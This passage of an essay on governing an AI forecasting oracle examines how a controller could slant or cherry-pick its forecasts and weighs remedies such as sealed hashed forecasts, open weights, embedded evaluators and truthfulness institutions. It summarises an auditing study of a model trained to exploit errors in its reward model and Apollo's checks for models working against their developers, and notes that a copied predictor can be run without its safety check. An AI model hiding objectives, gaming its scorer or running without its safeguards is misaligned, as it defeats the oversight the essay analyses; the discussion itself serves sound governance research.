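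*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in mathematical detail. Before training, software labels the data to separate "someone claimed that X is true" from "X is true". The system can then learn from human writing without treating every claim as a fact or imitating the people who made it. It starts with prior probabilities and updates them on the data, following Bayes' rule as closely as its computing power allows. Training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers.

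Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor trained like this is unlikely to be dangerous, because causing serious harm would take many false answers that all fitted together. Their theorem says that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both numbers should be small but doesn't measure them in a working system.

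The theorem is about hidden goals in the machine. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm, and they treat someone engineering the prior probabilities or the data as a separate concern. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) repeats the exclusion of deliberate harmful use in its plain-language summary.

An arms manufacturer would have good reason to tamper with the system's priors. Suppose honest priors and data give a 20% chance of war within ten years, or odds of 1 to 4. If the manufacturer multiplied the prior odds by six, the final odds would become 6 to 4, and the system would report a 60% chance. It would still be "honest" in the paper's sense, because its answer would depend only on its priors, its data and its limited ability to calculate.

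The controller would also have a say when more than one forecast could come true. The design leaves that choice to a separate program that follows "explicit, audited criteria". For the bank, those criteria would determine whether the forecast is 5% or 99%. This improves on an unexplained choice, but only if the auditors don't work for anyone who would profit from the bank's failure.

Nobody can yet test any of this on a finished Scientist AI. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the labelling software but doesn't supply a complete algorithm. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in June 2025 to build the system, began with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components (LawZero, 2026).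 In September Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026).

The funding makes it more likely that someone will build the system, but also raises the question of who will control it. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. Two governments are now among its largest backers. There is no sign that either has tried to influence what the system will predict, but they could presumably threaten to withdraw the money.

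### Rules for the people who ask

*Thinking Inside the Box*, the 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, also proposed rules for an oracle's operators. The operators would publish their questions in advance and make decisions by a nine-tenths vote. They would prefer questions with checkable answers and reversible consequences, and would promise not to ask any that would bring them power over others.

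Publishing the list of questions weakens premise 3, because people could see that the government planned to ask about pensions but not about a property tax. They could object before the answers came out, and rival predictors could record their own forecasts of the same events. However, some questions are alarming in themselves. If depositors learned that the government was about to ask whether their bank would survive the month, they might withdraw their money before the answer came out.

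Requiring nine-tenths of a panel to approve each question makes the oracle hard to misuse but easy to obstruct. Suppose the panel has ten members, each with an independent 20% chance of secretly serving the controller. The chance that at least nine do, enough to approve a question about planning a coup, is about one in 240,000. The chance that at least two do, enough to block a question about the property tax, is 62%. A lower threshold would suit questions whose answers everyone will see, since the main danger there is that nobody asks them.

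Asking an oracle only questions whose answers can be checked lets it build a track record, and using its answers only for reversible decisions limits the damage from a false one. A central bank can reverse a quarter-point interest rate rise made on bad advice, but a country can't undo starting a war. Both rules are sensible for an oracle's early years, but following them strictly would rule out most long-range questions, including some on which a reliable oracle would be most valuable.

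The promise not to seek power is the hardest rule to enforce, because the same question can serve different purposes. A police force may ask where crowds will gather so that it can keep roads clear or arrest the organisers. An operator could also break the promise in private, so outsiders would at least need a complete log of questions that the operator could not edit.

### Sealing forecasts in advance

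A controller could build a false reputation by making forecasts in private and publishing only the successful ones. Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing gives a 90% chance of heads on each of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, and 500 come up heads. If the controller quietly drops 444 of the 500 failures, the published record looks calibrated and skilful.

A cryptographic hash function can prevent this. It turns any text into a short string of characters, which serves as a fingerprint. Anyone can compute the fingerprint of a text in an instant, but with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same fingerprint. The controller would use it as follows:

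1. Before the event, write down the question, the forecast and a long random number.
2. Publish the fingerprint of this text on a numbered public list, along with a date for revealing the text.
3. On that date, publish the text itself.
4. Anyone can then compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one on the list. If the controller has changed even one digit of the forecast, the two won't match.

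The random number is necessary because there are only 101 whole-percentage forecasts from 0 to 100. Without it, a trader could compute the fingerprint of each one and see which matched.

The list also needs a penalty for forecasts that the controller never reveals. It makes sense to give each one a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

| How the coin forecaster's record is kept | Brier score |
|---|---|
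| All 1,000 forecasts revealed | 0.41 |
| 444 failures dropped without trace | 0.09 |
| 444 failures left sealed and scored as 1 | 0.49 |

The penalty makes hiding a failure worse for the controller than admitting it. The controller must keep a single list under its own name, because otherwise it could keep ten lists with different forecasts and later claim only the best.

Sealed forecasts weaken premise 1 if the controller's reputation depends on selective memory. They also weaken premise 3, because auditors get the whole record. But a fingerprint shows only that the controller hasn't changed a forecast since publishing the fingerprint. If the oracle's answer was 20% and the controller sealed 60%, the fingerprint will still match. Sealing also doesn't reveal questions that nobody asked, or let anyone check a forecast for 2046 any sooner.

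A controller could also publish a fingerprint of the oracle's trained parameters. An auditor with confidential access could then run the same oracle on the same question and check that it answers 60%, allowing a small margin because results may differ slightly on different hardware. This would catch a controller who edits answers after the oracle produces them, but not one who built the slant into the priors or the training.

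Sealing also doesn't stop insiders from acting on a forecast before its release. To prevent that, the controller would have to release each answer to everyone at the same time, as many statistical offices do with economic figures. The minister in the currency crisis could then not buy dollars on Monday and publish the forecast on Friday. But simultaneous release makes a bank run more likely, because every depositor sees the alarming forecast at once.

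For bank failures, it may be better to warn the deposit insurer a few hours early so it can prepare to pay depositors. If the controller publishes a fingerprint when it sends the warning, investigators can later establish what the insurer knew and when, and compare this with its officials' trades.

### Letting other people run the oracle

A controller who had to hand over complete copies of the oracle would find it much harder to withhold answers. The opposition and the courts could each run a copy. The opposition could ask about the property tax, and anyone with a copy could notice that it gave a 20% chance of war while the government was publishing 60%. This weakens premises 3 and 4. However, the copies would all share any slant the controller had put in during training, so their agreement would prove little. The controller might also keep improving its own version and leave everyone else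 with an old one.

More copies also mean more chances of theft. If each of ten holders has a 2% chance of losing its copy to thieves in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 18%.

Publishing the oracle's parameters for anyone to download would weaken premise 4 the most. The controller couldn't withdraw the copies, and independent researchers could search them for slants and retrain them, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1. Most people might keep using the controller's website out of habit, but anyone who became suspicious could switch to an independent copy.

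Openness carries a serious risk, because a powerful oracle that everybody can use may also help people do harm. If 100 million people use it and one in a million wants to kill as many others as possible, 100 people could ask it how to spread a disease or which water supply is least protected. Refusals and warnings help only while the owner controls the software. Scientist AI's safety check, for example, is separate code between the predictor and the public, so someone with a copy of the predictor could run it without the check.

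Keeping the oracle closed reduces that danger but leaves its full power with one controller, who may also have bad intentions. Bengio warns in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that intelligence can serve terrible goals, whether they belong to people or to the AI.

How much openness is worth the risk depends on the subject. Publishing every forecast of inflation and unemployment would help few people who want to kill, and it would make an economic slant much harder to hide. Open access to an oracle that can explain how to make a disease more contagious would be far more dangerous, because one person who used it successfully could kill more people than any rigged inflation figure would. A government could require open access to forecasts about public affairs, restrict the rest, and let an independent court review any refusal that looked like an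 attempt to avoid embarrassment. It could also favour predictors trained only on economics or weather, whose parameters would be much safer to publish.

### Auditors inside the laboratory

Some outsiders could inspect an oracle that is closed to the public. They might look for a hidden objective, which a few well-chosen questions are unlikely to reveal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Like the fourth team, the public would normally only be able to question an oracle.

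Access during development also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while the company uses it internally. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, is mainly worried about a model that escapes its developers' control. But the argument also applies to a controller, who could use an unreleased oracle to trade or plan a coup months before the public knew it existed.

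In late 2026 two leading companies began admitting such evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit, had started receiving access like an employee's. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the six METR evaluators at Anthropic can publish their findings without a company veto. Anthropic can require them to black out passages in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission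 to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something only from talking to employees, it can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

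These evaluators could weaken premise 3 more than any outside test, because they might see how a company trains its model and what its staff use it for. They are mostly looking for a different danger, though. Apollo will examine four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training didn't encourage them to work against their developers.
- Strong tests don't provoke them into doing so.
- They haven't tried to do so during internal use.
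- Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

An oracle trained by its owner to slant its forecasts could pass all four, since it would be doing what its developer intended.

To catch the owner misusing the oracle, evaluators would also need to read the questions that the owner and favoured clients ask. Anthropic's arrangement reasonably excludes customer data, because customers expect privacy. If an oracle's controller had the same rule and sold early forecasts to a ministry, the evaluators might never see the ministry's questions.

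The volume of material is another problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a leading AI company. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams. If a controller's staff asked an oracle 10,000 questions a day, ten of them about planning a coup, six evaluators who each read 100 different questions picked at random would have a 46% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. That is much better than no check at all, and software that flagged suspicious questions would improve the odds.

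Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. As thezvi notes, nobody forced OpenAI to invite evaluators, and a company that can invite them can presumably ask them to leave. A controller with something to hide might do that, although the evaluators' sudden departure would itself be a warning.

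### Who would judge the truth?

A law could require AI systems to be honest. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes holding them to a higher standard than people. The law punishes human lies only in special cases, such as fraud and perjury, and a prosecutor usually has to show what the speaker knew. Under the proposal, AI systems would instead have to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Independent institutions would test systems before release and judge complaints afterwards. If this worked, it would weaken premise 3, because the public could rely on the institutions to detect slants that ordinary users would miss.

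Probabilities are hard to judge by this standard, because nobody can call a 60% chance of war false when no war has happened yet. But a judge could ask whether 60% was a reasonable estimate given what the oracle knew. If the oracle's unedited answer was 20%, the controller would have to justify publishing 60%. The judge would need the same deep access as the evaluators. A ban on falsehoods also wouldn't stop the controller from leaving out the property tax, or from publishing calibrated but deliberately vague forecasts.

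Evans and colleagues acknowledge the more serious danger that political interests could capture the institution and use it for censorship and propaganda. If five oracles have different owners, and each independently has a 10% chance of slanting its forecasts in the government's favour, the chance that all five do so is one in 100,000. If a single institution can overrule all five, and the government has a 5% chance of capturing it, the chance of a uniform slant rises to at least one in 20. Real owners are less independent, but the comparison shows how a rule meant to keep oracles honest could create the monopoly in premise 4.

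Argentina's government did something similar without an oracle when its statistics agency reviewed the methods of economists whose inflation estimates contradicted the agency's. A truthfulness authority under the same secretary of commerce would probably have ruled those accurate estimates negligent falsehoods.

The risk of capture is a reason to limit such an institution's powers, but not necessarily to go without one. It could judge forecasts mainly by their outcomes, publish its reasons and let the accused oracle reply. Several institutions with different appointment procedures would be harder to capture than one. The most important limit may be on its penalties. An institution that can order an oracle to disclose its full record, but can't order anyone to stop publishing forecasts, would do far less damage if it were captured.
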